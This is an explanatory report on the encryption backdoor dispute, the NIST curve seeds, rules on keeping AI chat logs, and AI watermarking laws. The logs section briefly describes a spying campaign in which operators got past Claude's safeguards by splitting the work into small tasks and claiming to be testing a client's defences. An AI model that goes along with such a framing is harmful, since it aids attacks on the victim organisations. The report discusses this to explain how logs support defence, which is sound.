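| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The clock readings limit how much the NSA could have secretly influenced the choice. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to steer the choice toward a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the discovery completely rules out their method.

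Nobody knows why the designers skipped about half of the valid seeds, though the 30-bit count includes a generous allowance for this. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), one seed from a less common family of curves and most of the curves' starting points are also unexplained.

The suspicion had been weak even before the discovery. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that for it to be true, the NSA would have needed to know of a flaw that outside researchers had failed to find in more than 15 years of study. Anthropic says that most researchers already trusted the curves. But the NSA had given the public no way to check them, much as with the S-boxes in DES, and publishing the clock readings that are now known would have been enough. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular alternative that Bernstein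 designed, although methods that resist quantum computers will soon replace both.

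## The dispute over lawful access to encrypted data, 2015 to December 2026

CALEA left American phone customers free to encrypt their own calls, but few used encryption until companies began to encrypt data for them. Apple started protecting the data on lost or stolen iPhones in 2011, and Google did the same for Android several years later. WhatsApp, Signal and other messaging apps adopted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read the messages. A court could still order a company to hand over a customer's messages, but the company often had no readable copy.

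By 2015 governments were asking for access to encrypted data. James Comey, the director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear legal rules, not a backdoor. After the murders at the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, Prime Minister David Cameron said Britain should not allow any means of communication that the authorities could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

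### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) replied in *Keys under doormats* that nobody could guarantee the police such access without a serious risk that criminals would get it too. Many of these 15 computer scientists and security experts had worked on the 1997 paper about key recovery. The group accepted lawful police surveillance but objected to what the demands would do to everyone else's security. Neither Comey nor Cameron had published a technical plan, so the group analysed an often-suggested design.

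In this design, an app would encrypt the whole key for each message a second time, for an agency that holds escrow keys, and send this copy with the message. Lotus Notes had done the same with only 24 bits of each key.

The extra copy defeats a protection called forward secrecy. Apps with forward secrecy agree on a fresh key for each exchange and delete it immediately afterwards, so someone who breaks in later cannot read old messages. With escrow, anyone who stole the agency's private key could read every message the app had encrypted for the agency, including those recorded years earlier. The thief might also be able to forge messages, because modern apps often use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it.

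Access would also make systems more complex, and complexity causes security flaws. CALEA applies to carriers, which use similar equipment and can usually afford specialists. A general rule would reach hundreds of thousands of developers, each of whom would have to add a feature that is hard to test because the police use it in secret. Phone makers would have to verify requests from thousands of police agencies around the world and confirm that each agency had the phone. Factory-installed keys for each country's police would not help with the phones of foreign visitors, who are often the people of interest in terrorism cases.

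Abelson and colleagues expected a store of escrow keys to attract hackers, who had recently stolen the personnel records of many federal agencies from the single office that stored them. Engineers normally protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several people, but the police wanted access too quickly for either method to be practical.

Other governments would make the same demand. If American and British police could read messages, China would probably insist on access too, and an app maker would have to decide which countries' courts it trusted. German and French companies might refuse to use a system that the American government could open. Like key recovery in the 1990s, the scheme would need nearly every country to take part. Abelson and colleagues considered this the greatest obstacle.

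Their evidence came mostly from wiretap systems, including the Athens case and a Cisco design that an IBM researcher had found insecure in 2010. Salt Typhoon has since added to it. But nobody has run an escrow system for the world's messages, so the claim that one would be breached is still a forecast, though well supported. The argument is weaker for locked phones than for messages, because the police already have the phone, they can often wait a few days, and many companies keep spare keys to their employees' devices without disaster. Two of the most detailed later proposals therefore covered only phones.

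### Proposals for limited access

| Proposal | What it would reach | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Ozzie's CLEAR (2018) | Data on a locked phone | Police seize the phone, and its maker decrypts the key |
| Savage's scheme (2018) | Data on a locked phone | Police hold the phone for an extended period |
| GCHQ's silent participant (2018) | New messages and calls | The provider secretly adds the police to a chat |
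| Scanning on the device | Images or messages that match a list | Nothing; it checks every user |

Ray Ozzie, who created Lotus Notes and later became Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a scheme called CLEAR. A phone would encrypt its storage key with the manufacturer's public key and keep the encrypted key where anyone holding the phone could display it. Police with a court order would send the encrypted key to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and return the storage key. The phone would then unlock and permanently stop accepting changes. This would preserve the evidence and make a secret search difficult, because the owner would get back a phone that no longer worked.

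Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues pointed out in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (2018) that a thief who stole the manufacturer's private keys could open any phone it had made. They also described an attack, discovered by the cryptographer Eran Tromer, in which criminals prepare a phone so that police trying to open it unknowingly ask the manufacturer for the key to someone else's phone. Bellovin recalled in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that Tromer spotted the flaw at the meeting where Ozzie presented the scheme. A more careful design might prevent the attack, but the speed of its discovery supports the point about complexity.

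Bellovin and colleagues also raised practical objections. A suspect could defeat CLEAR by installing an app that adds its own layer of encryption. Many countries would probably demand unlocking centres on their own soil, which would spread the keys around the world. The group conceded that someone might develop the idea into a scheme without too much risk, but did not find this plausible. They called CLEAR a sketch with too few details to assess.

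In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), the computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed that a phone store a copy of its passcode in a component that the phone can write to but not read. Investigators could retrieve the passcode only after keeping the phone for an extended period. The ciphers would stay the same, and nobody could use the method to search millions of phones remotely.

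Savage's scheme addresses the objection about mass surveillance better than CLEAR does, but other problems remain. A suspect could add another layer of encryption, and an authoritarian government can hold a phone for as long as a democratic one can. If someone found a way to shorten the wait, the manufacturer might be unable to fix phones it had already sold. Abelson and colleagues had warned that fixing security hardware after sale is expensive and often infeasible. A physical delay also doesn't help with messages in transit, which an eavesdropper can copy without touching a phone.

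In November 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made the best-known proposal for access to encrypted messages. A messaging provider tells each phone which people, and therefore which keys, belong to a conversation, so under a warrant it could add the police as an extra participant without telling the others. The ciphers would work as before, and there would be no store of keys to steal. A reply on Lawfare, the website that had published the proposal, distinguished it from the more familiar arguments in the debate.

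A coalition of civil society groups, security researchers and companies rejected the proposal in an open letter in May 2019. Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019) describes the plan as a serious threat to cybersecurity, privacy and free expression. Apps usually announce a new participant, and some let users compare codes to check who holds the keys. To keep the police hidden, the provider would have to write software that suppresses these warnings and distribute it to ordinary users as well as suspects. A hacker or dishonest employee who gained control of the feature could join a conversation in the same way. The risk is smaller than with a stolen escrow key, because the intruder could not read old messages, but users could no longer trust the app to show who was listening.

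Scanning on the user's device avoids giving the police a key. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches, and the list would contain only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Within weeks, outsiders extracted the matching software from Apple's products and made pairs of different images that it treated as the same. Apple's further checks might have caught such false matches. The more lasting objection was that users could not inspect the list and that a government could demand that Apple add other material, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

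### What the police have shown

Police and prosecutors say that encryption makes them lose cases, but their figures have often been poor. Abelson and colleagues recall that in 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Federal figures for 2010 showed no such decline, but later reports show that encryption had become a real obstacle. In 2019 investigators met encryption in several hundred of about 3,200 wiretaps, and in most of those they could not read the messages.

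The FBI said that in one year it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones connected with investigations. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the bureau had counted many phones more than once, and that the correct number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Neither figure is a count of lost cases. Investigators can sometimes get the same evidence from a backup, a witness or the other person in a conversation, or find another way into the phone. After the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI went to court to make Apple help it open an attacker's iPhone, but a third party unlocked the phone first. Such methods depend on flaws that the manufacturer may later fix, so they don't always work.

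The evidence on child abuse is more troubling for supporters of encryption. Companies find most child abuse material by scanning files they can read. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material, recorded millions fewer incidents in 2024 than in the year before, and named wider end-to-end encryption as one of the reasons. The drop suggests that encryption hides some crimes that companies would otherwise have reported, but it does not show how many investigations the police lost, because many reports duplicate each other or concern people abroad.

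### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already allows the home secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which may require it to change its service so that the authorities can obtain data. According to press reports, officials secretly gave Apple a notice in January 2025 that covered the encrypted iCloud data of users worldwide.

In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. This optional setting extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data, including photos and device backups. Without it, Apple holds the keys to that data and can hand it over when the law requires, though some other categories remain end-to-end encrypted. Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, quotes an Apple support page saying that the company cannot switch the setting off for people who already use it. Apple plans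 to give them a period to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their accounts, but had not set a deadline as of September 2026.

The withdrawal is an observed effect of the dispute, although Apple has not published how many people it affects. The Record noted that Apple would not have been allowed to say that a notice was the reason, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was. When Apple announced the change, it said it had never built a backdoor and never would. New British users now have less protection than users in most other countries against someone who breaks into Apple's systems or an employee who misuses the keys. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen British users' data as a result, so this harm is still a prediction.

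Whittaker, the president of Signal, argued in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that nobody can undermine a network in one place without undermining it everywhere. Apple's response is a partial exception, because each person's stored data is separate and the company could remove the setting in one country alone. But a British user's backup can include messages from a friend abroad, who may have believed that only the two of them could read the conversation.

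The American government pressured Britain, and on August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that British officials had issued a new order in September. Constantin (2026), in *Britain didn’t drop its Apple backdoor*, describes the new order as narrower, covering only British users. If Apple complied, the direct effect on people elsewhere would be smaller, but the company would still have to build and guard a way into data that it had deliberately made itself unable to read.

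Apple challenged the government twice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed the first claim after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple began the second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have brought a related case. Much of the argument so far has been about secrecy. In February 2026 the information commissioner, who rules on freedom of information requests, decided that the Home Office did not have to confirm or deny whether it held information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

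The tribunal took a different view on November 19, ruling that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The government had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general about the issue but had forbidden the company to discuss it further with Congress (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had also authorised briefings to newspapers (Stanciuc, 2026).

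The judges have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can consider two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and the other is whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The ruling on the second could decide whether Britain can stop a company from offering encryption that the company itself cannot undo.

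Public hearings will also make the technical risk easier to judge. In 2025 the tribunal still planned to proceed on assumed facts because the government would not confirm the order, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*. Abelson and colleagues had asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements so that outsiders could look for weaknesses, which they cannot do when a notice's contents are secret.

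### Canada's Bill C-22

Bill C-22 would let the Canadian government require service providers to build technical capabilities for lawful access. With the intelligence commissioner's approval, a minister could also give any individual provider an order lasting up to two years. The House of Commons passed the bill on June 18, 2026, and the Senate sent it to its national security committee on October 22, according to MacSouverain's *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* (2026). On November 2, the privacy commissioner told senators that the bill still needed changes.

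The Commons had already added protections for encryption. As under CALEA, a provider would have to decrypt data only if it had supplied the encryption and held the key. The bill also forbids measures that create a "systemic vulnerability", meaning a weakness that exposes users in general. But Geist (2026) explains in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* that there is an exception for information about people already subject to a warrant or similar authority.

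The effect of this exception depends on whether the bill's definition covers the data that a measure exposes or the software that exposes it. Under GCHQ's silent participant proposal, the police would read only a suspect's messages, which might fall within the exception, but every user's app would contain the code that hides the police. MacSouverain reports that Geist considers the exception ambiguous because a capability aimed at one person could weaken encryption for everyone. The government maintains that the bill does not require backdoors.

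Police and technology companies both object to the bill. The commissioner of the Ontario Provincial Police said it would leave officers "hindered in our ability to prevent and solve crime". Nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups wrote that it could still force them to weaken encryption. The police complaint is some evidence that the protections would be effective, since officers would have little reason to object if they expected the bill to give them encrypted messages. However, a future minister could read the exception more broadly than the current minister does. The bill also bars the government from requiring providers to keep metadata, such as who contacted whom, for more than six months.

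### The French vote and the EU's scanning proposal

France nearly banned mandated encryption backdoors. The Senate had added Article 16 bis to a cybersecurity bill, which would have barred anyone from forcing encryption providers to deliberately weaken their security, for example with master decryption keys. The government asked the National Assembly to remove the article, arguing that it posed a major risk to national security and conflicted with lawful interception. On November 10, 2026, deputies voted 69 to 37 to remove it, with most of the Assembly's 577 members absent.

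MacSouverain reports that the interior minister promised the deletion would not authorise backdoors. That is true, because removing a ban does not order a company to do anything or weaken any existing product, but it leaves companies with one less legal defence if a later government demands a backdoor. The Assembly is scheduled to vote on the whole bill on November 17, after which a joint committee of the two chambers could still restore the article.

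The European Union has been debating a law on child abuse material since 2022. The European Commission's original proposal, which critics named "Chat Control", would have let authorities order services to search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children, even where the service used end-to-end encryption. Because a service cannot read messages encrypted this way, the search would in practice have had to take place on the user's phone before encryption. The proposal would have gone further than Apple's 2021 plan to compare photos with a list of known images, because detecting new images or grooming requires software to classify unfamiliar content.

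In November 2025, EU governments agreed on a position that did not require scanning. MacSouverain notes that the proposed law was still under negotiation a year later. If the final text leaves scanning voluntary, the objections to mandated scanning will apply mainly to companies that choose to scan, though a voluntary system could make a later mandate easier.

### The STOP CSAM Act

The American STOP CSAM Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), would let victims sue online services and app stores. It would not limit the strength of encryption or order companies to give access to encrypted data. According to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), a company could be liable if it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosted such material or helped in the exploitation of children. Recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk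 and ignoring it. Victims could claim either their actual losses or $300,000, with no time limit on suing.

Mullin (2026) reports in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that Senator Josh Hawley had the bill added to the Senate version of the annual defence bill. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes it, partly because a defence bill leaves little room for debate or changes. The House version does not contain the lawsuit provisions. As of December 5, 2026, the two chambers had not published their joint text, and a vote was likely the following week.

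The Chinese edition of the first article, *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026), explains that under the bill a court could not hold a company liable solely because it used end-to-end encryption, lacked the keys or declined to weaken its product. Victims could still offer these facts as evidence, for instance of the company's intent. A company accused of knowingly or recklessly hosting material could defend itself by showing that it could not remove the material without compromising encryption, but it would have to prove this at trial.

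More than 100 organisations that fight child exploitation and trafficking have asked Congress to keep the measure. They argue that victims deserve a way to win justice in court, and that companies will change their behaviour only if they can be sued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expects some companies to respond by weakening encryption or scanning private messages, particularly small services that could not afford to litigate long enough for the defence to help them. Apple's withdrawal in Britain makes this forecast more credible, since even one of the world's richest companies gave up a protection there while it fought the government in court.

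## Rules on keeping AI logs, 2024 to 2026

The company behind a chatbot normally has to process each message in readable form to answer it, unlike a messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption, which cannot read what its customers write. What a thief or a court can later obtain therefore depends mostly on what the chatbot company logs and when it deletes the logs. AI logs can contain whole conversations, or only facts about them, such as the time, the account and whether a filter flagged the conversation. In 2024 the European Union set a minimum storage time for some AI logs, and in 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

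### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by the risk their use poses. It bans a few uses and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. For some other systems, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. It leaves the rest largely unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or helping the police, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the current timetable.

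| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans added in 2026, and marking of AI-made content by some older systems |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

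The high-risk duties were originally set to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU's member governments approved the delay on June 29, 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and it was in force a month later. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

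### What high-risk systems must record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not list what each entry must contain.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a police database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. The log need not include the faces of passers-by who did not match, which are probably most of the sensitive data such a system handles.

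Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system and sell it under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both requirements apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

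EU data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month period for keeping logs as a legal baseline for deletion schedules. An employer that screens applicants with AI could therefore easily justify keeping its logs for six months, but would need another reason to keep personal details longer.

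These duties do not apply until December 2027, so they have had no measurable effect yet. They do not require OpenAI to keep every ChatGPT conversation, because using a powerful model does not by itself make a chat high-risk.

### How storage time changes exposure

A service that handles *N* conversations a day and keeps each for *R* days holds *N* × *R* at any moment. At a million conversations a day, it holds 30 million if it keeps them for 30 days and 180 million if it keeps them for 180. An intruder who stays unnoticed for *T* days can copy the stored conversations and the new ones as they arrive, *N* × (*R* + *T*) in total.

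| Storage time | Held at any moment | Available to an intruder who stays 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 million |
| 30 days | 30 million | 90 million |
| 180 days | 180 million | 240 million |

Keeping logs for 180 days instead of 30 makes a quick theft six times as large, but a 60-day intrusion less than three times as large, because the intruder also collects the logs created during those 60 days. A service that stores nothing is still exposed to someone who can watch its live traffic, as phone carriers were when intruders got into their networks.

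The content of the logs matters at least as much as their number. Six months of entries that record only times and software versions could do less harm than one day of full conversations about people's health or marriages.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. They say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT gives some users the text without payment. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to prove the second claim.

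OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. The newspapers argued that people who used ChatGPT to obtain articles were more likely to delete their chats. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI save everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company had not said whether it would do so without an order.

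On May 13, 2025, an order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. By contrast, privacy law takes precedence over the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. Large organisations could still buy a version that was exempt, ChatGPT Enterprise. The order also did not cover the education version or businesses with zero-retention contracts, under which OpenAI never stores prompts or answers.

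Wang told OpenAI in May that the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In a June filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that the newspapers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the tens of billions of chats it already kept, and that compliance would take months of engineering. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

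The duty to save newly deleted chats lasted 136 days. The two sides agreed to end it as of September 26, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved this on October 9 in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the newspapers had named, most of them apparently news sites.

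OpenAI says the saved chats date from April to September 2025, probably because some chats users deleted in April were still awaiting removal when the order arrived. If users deleted a million chats a day, the company would have held about 166 million deleted chats by late September, compared with the usual maximum of 30 million. OpenAI put the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen them.

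*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises AI companies to build controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. Such controls would make it easier for a court to issue a narrow order. A company that had them could also no longer argue that a broad order is technically too difficult.

### Handing over 20 million conversations

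The newspapers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so it predated the preservation order.

In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names, contact details and numbers does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It cited the newspapers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were specifically relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI had offered to search for those chats and describe the rest using automatic labels, so that nobody would have to read them.

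Wang also considered the other chats relevant because they could show how people normally use ChatGPT, which bears on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had relied on the sample's small size relative to the tens of billions of stored logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the chats. Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

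Giving chats to opposing lawyers under court supervision is very different from losing them to a thief. But it still lets more people see sensitive data, and the users who wrote the chats had no say in it.

The newspapers say that OpenAI has deleted too much. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions against the company, accusing it of destroying evidence and of hiding for two years that it could search its logs and training data for their articles (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

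### Leaks of chats and identity documents

The best-documented leaks of AI chats were unrelated to retention laws. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Chinese law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but the entries went back only about three weeks, and nothing links the database to that requirement.

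A larger exposure came to light in early 2026, when the news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI because its operator had misconfigured a database. No known law required the operator to keep the messages. Researchers found both open databases, and it is not clear whether anyone else copied the data first.

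Laws that require age checks can create a different store of sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had got into a customer support system run by a contractor and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age.

Discord had begun checking ages in Britain that year under the Online Safety Act, but it also asked for documents to enforce its own minimum age. Its announcement did not separate the people checked for each reason, so it is unclear how much of the damage resulted from the law. The Act requires some services to check ages but does not require them to keep copies of passports. Discord's contractor could have deleted each photo after settling the appeal.

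Companies also collect identity documents when no age-check law requires it. In July 2025 intruders copied about 72,000 images from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated. Around 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that the app had used to verify members. Tea said it had kept the images to meet law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying, but did not name a law.

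Poor security was the immediate cause in all of these cases. A retention rule would not have caused the exposure of DeepSeek's database, but the exposure could have been much larger if the database had held six months of chats.

### Logs as a safeguard

Deleting logs quickly also helps people who misuse AI. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful project that someone has divided into harmless-looking steps. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators gave Claude small technical tasks and told it they were testing a client's defences.

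Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, closed the accounts and notified victims. An investigation like this depends on records that connect many requests. Without them, Anthropic might still have blocked individual requests, but identifying the victims would have been much harder. Logs also help a developer find out why a safeguard failed and fix it, which is the purpose of the AI Act's logging duties.

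Zero-retention contracts remove much of this evidence. They have legitimate uses, such as helping a hospital protect patients' records. A provider can still run automatic filters while it processes a request, but if a filter misses something, nobody at the provider can review the request later. The customer may have its own logs, but these are little help if the customer is misusing the model. A provider can reduce the risk by checking who its customers are before it offers such a contract.

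Evidence from outside AI shows that a privacy rule can weaken a safeguard. In December 2020, the EU's privacy rules for phone calls and text messages began to cover online messaging services, and Facebook stopped scanning its European users' messages for child abuse images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 58% fewer reports concerning the EU over the next 18 weeks. This figure measures reports, not crimes or rescued children, but it shows how quickly detection can fall when a company thinks the law forbids scanning. In 2021, the EU passed a temporary exemption so that companies could scan again.

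No comparable figure exists for AI. Companies publish examples of misuse they have caught, but not how many cases they would have missed if they had kept logs for less time. No one can therefore say whether six months is better than 30 days for the systems the AI Act covers, or whether 30 days is enough for a chatbot.

### Ways to keep less and still find misuse

A provider can keep some conversations longer than others. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep chats for up to two years if its safety classifiers flagged them, and to keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, flags one in a thousand, and keeps flagged conversations for two years and the rest for 30 days. It would hold about 30.7 million conversations, compared with 730 million if it kept everything for two years. But chats the classifiers miss would be deleted after a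 month. The flagged chats are also likely to be unusually sensitive, and some will belong to innocent people.

OpenAI kept the chats it had to save in separate storage, which limits who can reach them but does not reduce the amount of data. An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account should not be able to reach these chats. OpenAI also compresses its older logs and moves them offline, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. This makes casual browsing difficult, but a court still ordered the company to retrieve 20 million chats.

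Another option is to record events without content. A log might show that an account sent 4,000 requests overnight and that a filter blocked 300 of them, without storing what the person wrote. That could be enough to detect an automated attack or a stolen account. But no one could use the log to check whether the filter was right, and a record of who used a service and when can itself be sensitive.

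Anthropic's researchers described a middle course in December 2024. Their tool, Clio, has an AI model summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. It helped them find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. Clio needs the full text at first, but a provider could delete it after the analysis and keep only the summaries.

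The AI Act seems to leave room for most of these designs, because Article 12 requires systems to log events but rarely specifies what the logs must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a list of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors is not enough where people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. Many failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from a person who did not really check the AI's work, and the paper says logs should capture this too. Such logs would explain more accidents, but they would also record more about employees. The European standards that could settle how much detail is enough were still unfinished in October 2026.

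## Watermarking and labelling rules for AI content, 2025 to 2026

Several governments now require AI-generated content to contain a mark, so that anyone who comes across it can check where it came from. China's rules took effect in September 2025 and the European Union's in August 2026, and California has passed a similar law. A company's logs can also show that its AI made a particular picture, but outsiders cannot search them.

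Unlike the encryption export rules, which limited a safeguard, these rules require companies to add one. They could still do harm if they required companies to use a weak mark, or if the tools they require for checking marks also helped people defeat those marks.

### What the three laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, sound and video those systems produce. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

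The duty began on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extended the deadline to December 2 for systems already on the market. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

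The Act does not name a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. A company that signs this voluntary code must attach a signed record to each image, sound, video or document file and add a hidden watermark. Plain text cannot carry an attached record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts need neither. The company must also offer a free detector.

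The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that do not sign have to show regulators that their own measures are adequate. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies but does not prove it, because the code, unlike an official technical standard, creates no legal presumption of compliance.

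According to *Mapping AI Policy*, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to provide watermarking and records of origin. The law covers image, video and sound systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text systems. The hidden mark must identify the company, the system and the time of creation, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The company must also give the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

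China relies more on platforms to identify AI content. AI services must put a hidden label in each file's metadata, and often a visible one on the content. Platforms check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A service can leave off the visible label if a user asks, but it must then keep a record of that user for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

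| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, sound, video | Images, sound, video | Text, images, sound, video |
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the code | A durable hidden disclosure | Metadata; a watermark is optional |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some published text | If the user wants one | In many cases |
| Free public detector | Yes, but companies can limit text detectors to experts | Yes | Not required |

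### Metadata and watermarks

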